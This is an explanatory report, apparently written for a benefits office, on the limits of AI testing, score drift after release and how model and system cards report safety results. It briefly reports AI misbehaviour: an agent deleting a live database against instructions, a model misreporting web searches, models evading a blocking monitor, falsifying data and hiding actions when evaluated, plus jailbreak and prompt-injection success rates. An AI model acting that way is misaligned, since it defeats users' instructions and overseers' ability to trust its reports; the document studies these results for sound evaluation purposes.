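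*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand without failure is therefore only 50%. Applied to prompts instead of hours, the formula gives the benefits assistant a 50% chance of passing all of the next 300 prompts and a 10% chance of passing all of the next 2,700. Someone with strong prior evidence could be more confident, but mostly because of that evidence rather than the test.

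Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers increased the total testing time nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired system requires another long run without failures.

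The office could also combine several unreliable safeguards, but it can multiply their failure rates only if they fail independently. Suppose the benefits assistant's model gives harmful answers to 1% of hostile requests and its filter misses 1% of harmful answers. Multiplying the rates gives one failure in 10,000 hostile requests, but a polite, ambiguous request might get past both safeguards. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and different versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. To confirm the one-in-10,000 rate directly, the office would need to run about 30,000 prompts through the whole system without a failure.

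Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options, which were to accept a lower reliability requirement or to give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation guidance for demanding very low failure rates but certifying software on grounds, mainly good practice and documentation, that could not show it met those rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

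Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their own paper 20 years on in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that fast simulations now make very long tests feasible, but that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the method for deciding which outputs are correct. The same doubt applies to AI judges, whose false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures when failures are this rare. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

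In 1993 they mainly recommended designing systems that people can check. Engineers should keep designs simple, change trusted designs in small steps, and put safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems. They should also avoid depending on extremely reliable software. UK nuclear guidance, for instance, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them to add separate safety mechanisms. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) adds that no system is dependable in every respect, so developers must state explicitly what they claim and under what conditions.

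A language model isn't a simple design, so the benefits office would have to rely mostly on separation. If the assistant has no access to claimants' records, it can't disclose them, and the office doesn't need to test 30,000 prompts to establish a low rate of leaks. An ordinary program could calculate each appeal deadline and display it beside the assistant's answer. Caseworkers could keep checking every claim before payment, so a harmful answer about hiding income wouldn't be enough to get a false claim paid.

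## Do scores measured before release hold once the system is in use?

The published result of zero failures in 300 test requests rules out a failure rate above about 1%, but only for similar requests to the assistant the testers ran. After launch, claimants may ask questions the testers never thought of, the office may change the assistant, and the benefit rules may change. Any of these can make a sound score inapplicable. Confidence intervals don't account for this loss of external validity.

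### Claimants ask different questions

A score is an average over the test questions, so it depends on their mix. Suppose again that the passages support 96% of claims in answers to simple questions and 86% in answers to complicated ones. If one test question in five is complicated, the faithfulness score is 0.94. After launch, people with simple questions may find what they need elsewhere on the website, so that three in five questions reaching the assistant are complicated. The score then falls to 0.90. The assistant handles each kind of question as well as before, but the share of unsupported claims has risen from 6% to 10%.

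Claimants also word the same question in ways the testers didn't. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on tasks from two benchmarks and on five rewordings of each task that kept its meaning. Most of the leading models did almost as well on the reworded tasks in simulated customer service, but several did much worse on reworded open-ended research tasks, perhaps because a small misreading can lead to a completely different search. The benefits assistant's work is closer to customer service, so this is weak evidence that it would handle rewordings well.

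Red-team prompts may be further from real use. Kaur compared two well-known adversarial sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the sets had a similarity to one another of 0.18 when measured by shared words and 0.19 when measured by a language model's numerical representation of their meaning. Similarity between the sets and the real queries was about 0.06 on both measures.

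Hostile prompts can be expected to differ from ordinary questions. The result shows that a failure rate on these sets doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic, but the real queries came from ordinary users, so it doesn't show how close the sets are to what real attackers write. Kaur accepts that an adversarial set could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

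Without an assumption that links the test to real use, zero failures in testing puts no limit on the failure rate in use. If the assistant fails on every polite request for help with fraud but on no other prompts, and the testers wrote no polite requests, it would pass the test whether they wrote 300 prompts or 300,000. It would still fail on half of the fraud requests in real use if half of them were polite.

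Even scores on secret tests may not hold once a system is in use. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, as PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. This prevents developers from training on the questions. But NIST warns that the programme has few datasets so far, and that nobody should assume its results predict performance across all real applications.

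### The office changes the assistant

The assistant can change a lot while its name stays the same. The developer may replace the model with a newer version. The office may add a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, loosen the filter after complaints about refusals, upload new guidance, or connect a tool that looks up payment dates. Each change produces a system that nobody has tested, and even a small change can matter, as when a system prompt affected Claude Opus 5's child safety scores.

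Some changes come from outside the office. Rabanser and colleagues point out that databases move, data formats change and other teams revise the documents an AI system relies on. The models in their study mostly coped well when the researchers renamed tools or reordered data fields, but these are only a few of the changes a deployed system might meet. The researchers recommend repeating tests at regular intervals because performance may decline unnoticed.

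*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. In the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the researchers could not separate the effects of those updates from the effects of changes in what users asked. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in a model's first week may no longer be accurate in its third month.

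### The rules change

An assistant can also get worse because the law changes and nobody updates the guidance. The 60-day appeal deadline went out of date this way, but the faithfulness score did not change. If 8% of claimants were asking about the deadline and getting correct answers, the share of correct answers fell by 8 points the day the limit became 30 days.

Rerunning the test wouldn't reveal the problem if its reference answers also contain the old 60-day limit. An assistant that gave the new limit would then lose points. The office has to update its reference answers whenever it changes its guidance, and record the date on which each answer was correct.

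New rules also lead people to ask new questions. When the government announces a new benefit, thousands of people may ask about something that neither the test nor the guidance covers.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have some of the best evidence on whether scores hold after release, because they record what happened to each patient. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

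*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Results for individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so none reached the bottom of Epic's range. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan, the model's alerts caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results from 0.47 to 0.83, some of them better than those in the review.

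*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the shortfall. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Epic had also measured success against outcome labels that weren't clinical definitions of sepsis, and the model may not have transferred well between hospitals.

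Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the figure held up when Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, where they found values of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Each health system had first adjusted the model using its own past patients, which probably improved the results. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

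A hospital couldn't work out from a good AUROC where to set the model's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set it at a risk score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had copied the second's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The benefits office could have the same difficulty with its filter if the developer chose the cut-off for blocking an answer using another organisation's traffic.

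Language systems have well-known failures but few records this complete. Rabanser and colleagues cite news reports that a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. These cases prove that such failures can happen, but not how often they do or whether the rate was higher than tests had suggested. Rabanser and colleagues believe their metrics would have exposed both weaknesses before release. That is plausible, but they matched each failure to a metric after it had happened.

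### Forecasts checked against ChatGPT traffic

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI directly tested whether misbehaviour rates measured before a release predict the rates in use, which few studies have done. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts. After release, the same judge measured the rates in real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

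OpenAI also had a more traditional test of "challenging prompts" taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The table compares the two methods for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. It covers five of the nine categories that both methods measured, and the last two columns give cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Challenging prompts failed | Simulated rate | Rate in use |
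|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 7.7% → 0.0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 100.3 → 92.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |

For help with non-violent crime, the category closest to benefits fraud, failures on the challenging prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate in use fell by only about a seventh. On extremism, all four models had a perfect score, while the rate in use rose eighteenfold, fell by more than half and then rose almost sixfold. These rates are so low that a handful of conversations can change them a lot, but the perfect scores reflected none of these changes.

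Across all the releases, a rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the rate they measured stayed at zero. The simulation's lead narrows when smaller changes are included, with 20 of 27 directions predicted correctly against 16 for the challenging prompts.

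Forecasting the rate itself was harder. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their simulation would forecast rates better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The data did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot, it was closer in 8. It also beat estimates based on the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, though the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the results and don't treat it as confirmed.

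The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers used the test set-up to have GPT-5.4 answer again in its own conversations. This removed any difference in what users asked, but large errors remained, so most of the error came from differences between the test set-up and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For releases a few months apart, with broadly similar users, a mismatch in configuration caused more error than changes in the questions. A benefits office whose test came from a different organisation couldn't assume that changes in the questions would matter less.

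The same judge produced the forecasts and the later measurements, so a consistent mistake would affect both. Close agreement therefore shows that the method can predict the rates the judge measures, which may differ from the true rates. OpenAI also studied its own models, using conversations that outsiders can't inspect. When the researchers tried the method with WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on WildChat were still right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better.

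### Measuring the assistant in use

After launch, the office can draw a random sample of conversations and have caseworkers label the answers. With 500 conversations a month and about 90% of answers correct, the margin of error is roughly 2.6 percentage points. A sample this size works well for measuring common problems but not rare ones. If 20 of 10,000 monthly conversations are requests for help with fraud, the office should expect to find only one in its sample. It could search the logs for such requests and label them all, but a keyword search would miss those that are politely worded.

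Privacy rules also limit which conversations the office can sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. A claimant who opts out because her case is sensitive, or who uploads a letter from the office, may get worse answers than the claimants in the sample.

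The office may not know which group a claimant belongs to either. It can usually tell what language someone writes in, but not their age or whether they have a disability. Even hospital records have gaps. One health system in the study by Wong and colleagues had no race recorded for 8% of visits. Suppose the office's sample includes 100 people it knows to be disabled, 90 of whom got correct answers, and 80 people whose status is unknown. If 30 of those 80 are disabled and 15 of those 30 got wrong answers, then 81% of the disabled claimants in the sample got correct answers, rather than the 90% calculated from the known cases.

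Real conversations can also become test items. Before an update, the office could replay last month's questions to the new version, as Williams and colleagues did. To estimate a rate, it would have to sample those questions at random. A collection of past failures is useful for checking that old faults haven't returned, but it has the same weakness as the challenging prompts. Replays test only the next reply, so they can't show how claimants would respond to the new version.

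Tools make replays harder, because the assistant's answer may depend on what a database contained that day. For a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools. At first, a judge that saw a real and an imitated session side by side mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. To replay its own assistant's conversations, the office would need at least dated copies of its guidance.

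To check consistency, the office can send the same question several times. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and calculated

outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. Suppose two assistants are both right 60% of the time. One always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right, and its consistency is 1. The other gets every question right in three runs out of five, and its consistency is 0.04. The office could fix the first by working through the 40 questions it gets wrong. With the second, two claimants who ask the same question may get different answers, and no list of bad topics would help. In a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that draws on the same research, a group of researchers at Princeton University therefore ask NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

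Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The customer service benchmark had only 26 tasks, though, with five runs each. With so few runs, an assistant that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 on this measure instead of 0. Consistent mistakes also raise the score, so an assistant that always gave the old 60-day deadline would score 1. The office should do all five runs on the same day, so that an update doesn't look like randomness, and repeat the whole set each month to detect drift.

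Finally, the office can count incidents, such as complaints, corrections by caseworkers, and appeals that arrived late because of the assistant's advice. Incident reports can reveal serious failures too rare to appear in a sample. The Princeton researchers point to US aviation as a model, where people can report safety problems anonymously through a structured system.

Incident counts are poor estimates of a failure rate because they depend on how many people report failures. If the assistant gives 100 wrong deadlines a month and 2% of the people affected complain, the office hears about two. Adding a complaint button might double that number even if the assistant stayed the same. A claimant who dropped her appeal because the assistant wrongly told her she was too late has no reason to complain, since she believes the advice. To find people like her, the office would have to contact a random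 sample of those who asked about appeals and never filed one.

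## What do published model cards and system cards report?

The office can't sample the assistant's conversations before launch, so it has to choose a model on other evidence. Much of that evidence comes from the developer's documentation, usually a model card or system card.

### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a document of a page or two that would accompany every trained model and state its purpose, its limits and how well it worked. Above all, they asked developers to break the results down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups, as Gebru and Buolamwini had done in *Gender Shades*. Their two examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each does one narrow job, so a reader could use the card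 to decide whether the model suited a particular purpose and which people it would serve badly.

A system card is meant to cover a whole product. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described the risks testers had found and what the company had done about them before release. Such a card helps a reader judge whether the developer was right to release the system, which is a different question from whether the system suits a benefits office. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model to explain its capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to deploy it. The company also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models together, on a separate schedule.

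Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. Anthropic called its document for Claude 2 a model card and its document for Claude Opus 5 a system card, though much of the latter is about the model rather than any product built on it. The Opus 5 document is more than 190 pages long, so few caseworkers will read all of it.

### Two current cards side by side

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared about six weeks after Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The table compares how the two companies report on harmful requests, bias and factual accuracy.

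| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for harmful requests | Safe completion rate | Harmless response rate |
| Source of the prompts | Real conversations that earlier OpenAI models handled badly | Requests that break Anthropic's usage policy |
| Configuration | Model without system-level safeguards | Final model, "with safeguards" unless stated |
| Bias | No test in the sections on model safety, health or hallucinations | Political even-handedness and BBQ |
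| Factual accuracy | Share of replies with any error, and share that repeat an error a user had reported | Accuracy, hallucination and overconfidence |
| Overall conclusion on harmful requests | As good as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 |

A safe completion rate of 96% from one company and a harmless response rate of 96% from another are not directly comparable, because the companies use different prompts and policies. A company with a stricter policy counts more answers as failures, so it could report a lower score for a safer model.

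The row on configuration is hard to interpret because Anthropic's description is ambiguous. OpenAI switches off the classifiers that screen real conversations to see how the model behaves without them. Anthropic states that its tests include safeguards, but the passage doesn't specify whether these include filters, which would make the tested system closer to the finished product. The passage contrasts the final model with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards, so "with safeguards" may mean only that the model had been trained to refuse.

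Neither company's summary includes a faithfulness score like the office's 0.94. An office that wants to know whether the model will keep to the office's guidance would have to look elsewhere or run its own test.

### How the choice of prompts affects the comparison

Both companies mainly compare the new model with their own earlier ones. OpenAI built its "Production Benchmarks" around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

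Choosing prompts this way also tends to favour the newer model. If a teacher makes a test out of the questions one pupil got wrong, another pupil of the same ability will probably do better on it. Similarly, the newer model's improvement on these prompts may be real, but some of it comes from the choice of prompts. Williams and colleagues also found that such prompts are weak predictors of behaviour in use.

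The effect is probably larger in the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's training to refuse. In one biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 5.8% of the attacks and Astra withstood 97.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that the low score for GPT-5.6 Sol is expected, because other models wrote these attacks specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

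The jailbreak table is one of the better ones in the card because it includes 95% confidence intervals, including 95.6% to 98.7% for Astra. It omits the number of prompts, but a reader can estimate it from the intervals. In the cybersecurity category, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 57.0%, with an interval of 51.9% to 62.1%, which implies about 360 prompts under the standard error formula. The other categories give similar estimates, so each probably has slightly more prompts than the office's suite.

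### Summaries and detailed results

Most readers will see only a card's summary, which can sound more favorable than the results. Anthropic's summary states that Claude Opus 5 maintained high harmless response rates. Its 96.3% rate on single requests can fairly be called high, but the share of responses that failed had risen by about half since Claude Opus 4.8.

In its section on harmful requests, OpenAI concludes that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol "across all safety evaluations". This seems to refer only to the tests in that section, because a later table gives Astra some lower scores. On cybersecurity conversations from real use, Astra's average safety score was 0.970, compared with 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no intervals for these averages, so the difference could be due to chance.

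The cybersecurity score is an average of marks given to each response, from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe), so it isn't a pass rate either. A score of 0.970 could mean that 3% of responses were clearly disallowed or that 6% were borderline, and the difference matters to an office worried about rare but serious failures.

The summary also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones, but the detailed biology results show the usual trade-off between the two. With Astra, the share of harmless biology requests refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI describes as a slight regression. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found the same pattern with its own questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

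OpenAI's own score for the most severe biology requests was 99.8% and SecureBio's was 82.9%, but the two tests used different prompts and counted different things. OpenAI counts any safe response as a success, whereas SecureBio counts refusals, including replies that don't really answer. A model could answer a dangerous question with general textbook information and pass only OpenAI's test.

Sometimes a metric's definition is unclear. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI writes that it evaluates whether *any* response in a conversation breaks the policy, then defines the metric as the share of messages that comply. If one of ten replies breaks the policy, the conversation fails under the first description but scores 90% under the second.

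### Results for different groups of people

Mitchell and colleagues most wanted performance broken down by group, but the main safety results include little of it. OpenAI tests Astra separately for users under 18, but those tests apply stricter rules for teenagers and don't compare how well Astra serves teenagers and adults.

Anthropic's card has a section on bias that includes BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, but BBQ doesn't measure whether Polish speakers get worse answers than English speakers. The card's three multilingual benchmarks are closer to what the office needs. Anthropic also states in its description of the model that output quality varies by language, so the office has good reason to test its own languages.

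OpenAI has tested political bias outside its system cards. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the company designed a 500-prompt evaluation from its own rulebook for model behaviour and reported that GPT‑5 reduced political bias by about 30%. OpenAI ran the test itself and acknowledged that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. The result could help someone track OpenAI's models over time, but another company's bias score would measure something different.

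The group results are missing partly because these models have no single purpose. The developer of a smile detector can test it on each group of people it should work for, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it for housing benefit or homework. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for such models in advance, because fairness depends on the context. They instead propose specifying the processes that providers and deployers should each follow.

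This division of labour is reasonable, but developers should still report results by language, because the languages are known in advance and a developer is better able to test dozens of them than a benefits office is.

### Accuracy, hallucination and length

OpenAI measures factual errors by rerunning ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a mistake by an earlier model. It calculates the share of new replies that contain any error and the share that repeat the reported one. These measures are useful for tracking progress, but OpenAI warns against treating them as hallucination rates in ordinary use. People reported the original answers because they were wrong, so even the same model might make fewer errors on a second attempt.

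Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 but hallucinates slightly more. This can happen if the newer model declines fewer questions. The figures below are invented.

| Out of 100 questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 23 |
| "I don't know" | 30 | 17 |

The newer model gives ten more right answers and three more wrong ones. A quiz player would prefer it, but the benefits office might not, because a claimant who is told "I don't know" can phone the office, while one who is given a wrong deadline may never find out that it was wrong. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure, which would make the extra errors harder to spot.

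HealthBench, which tests AI health advice, shows how a scoring rule can determine which model looks better. Longer answers tend to earn more points because they are more likely to include what graders look for. OpenAI therefore deducts points for answers of more than 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. It publishes the formula and the scores before and after the adjustment.

| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
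|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 3,228 | 1,573 |
| Score before adjustment | 64.1 | 59.5 |
| Score after adjustment | 60.5 | 60.8 |

GPT-6 Sol is well behind before the adjustment and slightly ahead after it. Both scores are defensible, since a patient may prefer an answer half as long, but some of the missing text may have been important. OpenAI publishes both, so readers can decide for themselves.

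### Same name, different test

Results from two companies may not be comparable even when both appear to have used the same test. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards both include a Gray Swan test of prompt injection with 15 attempts per scenario. Attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's card and 8.5% against Astra in OpenAI's, but these figures do not establish that Claude is four times as resistant.

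GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, with an attack success rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic's version contained 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's 1,810, so the difference probably comes at least partly from the attacks. Claude Opus 5 still looks stronger than Astra when each is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, because its rate is a tenth of Sol's and Astra's is roughly a third. That comparison is sound only if the two sets of attacks were equally hard for all three models, which nobody has shown.

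Scores can change within one card too. In one OpenAI test, a second model blocks a command and the tested model has to accept the decision. The main text reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, while an appendix added after OpenAI updated the test reports 7.3%. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. A reader who compares scores from an old card and a new one may therefore be comparing two versions of a model, two versions of a test, or both.

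Google has used another format that prevents comparison. Its 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave automated safety results only as changes from Gemini 2.0 Flash: 4.1% worse for text prompts and 9.6% worse for images. Google deserves credit for publishing a decline, but without the underlying rates, readers can't tell whether either model breaks the safety policy rarely or often.

### Revisions after publication

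OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three dates that month, each recorded in a change log.

- On 9 September, it removed a chart, renamed a metric and expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model respects restrictions and is honest with users.
- On 22 September, it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. It also added results for two smaller models.
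- On 29 September, it added results for "dots", which are agents based on Astra that work continuously on a user's behalf.

The log is good practice. Without it, someone who had copied the health scores into a report on 10 September could not easily learn that they were wrong. The entry would be more useful if it also gave the old scores, so that readers could see how much the mistake mattered.

The first revision also changed the summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated launch day, states that Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and gives supporting results. The revised card makes the same claim but adds a sentence directing readers to the tests' limitations, including the model's awareness that it is being tested. OpenAI also added a warning that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

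Some of the card's outside testers were more cautious from the start. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, tested Astra for three days and found little misbehaviour. It concluded that this wasn't substantial evidence either way, because testing time was short and the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, worries because Astra misbehaves less often in tests but is better at hiding its actions when it tries to. OpenAI reports both findings in its summary, so critics can use its own evidence to disagree with it.

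### What audits have found

Two cards from large companies may not be typical. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, taken from leaderboards, the output of common testing software and contributions from other researchers.

They first checked whether each result was reported with the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, this meant only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, it also included the software used to run the test, the plan for the evaluation and its limits. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%.

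Both the developer and a third party had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the third parties had reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had reported none.

These figures cover only what the software extracted into the database. If it missed details that developers did report, such as a temperature setting in a footnote on page 150, the true gap is smaller. But for a reader comparing dozens of models, information that hard to find is not much more useful than missing information.

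The audit also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs, so other parties rarely check a reported figure. That one party is often an independent leaderboard rather than the developer. Reuel and colleagues found that the developer alone reported results for 15.1% of the pairs for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. The audit applied the same threshold to every benchmark and ignored sampling error, so chance may explain some of these differences, especially on small benchmarks. Different evaluation settings may explain others, but readers can't check this if the organisations didn't publish their settings.

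Background information was scarce too. The researchers looked for 28 items about each benchmark and its results, such as what the benchmark is meant to measure and its known limitations. The median benchmark had about three of them (10.7%).

Kaur looked more narrowly at harm rates in nine public documents from AI developers. Only one result in the nine included the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly related the trials were, which readers need to know to calculate the effective sample size. Kaur describes this review as preliminary.

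One of the nine, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, counts harmful results by prompt but doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Anthropic reported four cases, among 328 prompts, in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts (95% interval 0.3% to 3.1%). But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate per response matters because users receive individual responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, and the other prompts produced none, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

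The Astra card reports more counts than Kaur's review might suggest, though mostly for other kinds of behaviour. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research counted 17 runs in 10,000 in which Astra falsified data. For the fixed jailbreak prompts, the closest equivalent to the office's 300, OpenAI gives percentages and intervals but no counts.

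The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and customers' use of them. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies, so not all of the fall reflects companies becoming more secretive. The range of scores is perhaps more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and IBM's result suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

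### Why developers withhold detail

The most obvious reason to withhold details is that attackers could use them. OpenAI prepares an internal report on its safeguards and publishes a summary that leaves such details out. Withholding makes sense for a working jailbreak or a precise account of what a filter misses. Some test prompts are also sensitive because they come from real conversations, and removing names may not hide who wrote them.

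Developers also keep test questions private to avoid contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the questions or answers. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated its models' scores on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on that test but 5.5% on an internal version built from recently disclosed flaws. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

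Cost is a more complicated reason. Documentation takes staff time. Reuel and colleagues built a tool that collects information automatically because, they observe, developers have never widely adopted forms that someone has to fill in by hand. Running the tests can cost far more. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip. Few outsiders could afford to repeat that, even with full instructions.

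None of these reasons explains the most basic omissions. Publishing the number of prompts in a test, or how often human reviewers agreed with the judge, wouldn't tell an attacker anything useful or help a model memorise the answers. Developers must already have the counts to calculate a percentage. Kaur makes a similar point about upper bounds, which a laboratory can calculate from data it already holds. The benefits office could reasonably accept a developer's refusal to send it the 300 prompts, but it should be more suspicious if the developer won't say how many times it ran each one.

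## What should a report of evaluation results contain?

Several government bodies and research groups have drawn up lists of what a report of evaluation results should contain.

### Five proposals

NIST's proposal is AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October, and the International Network's guide still links to the draft.

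The draft's main advice on reporting, which Smith (2026) summarises in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, is to give a confidence interval or standard error with each score and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft note that its last part also suggests reporting results for individual test items and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

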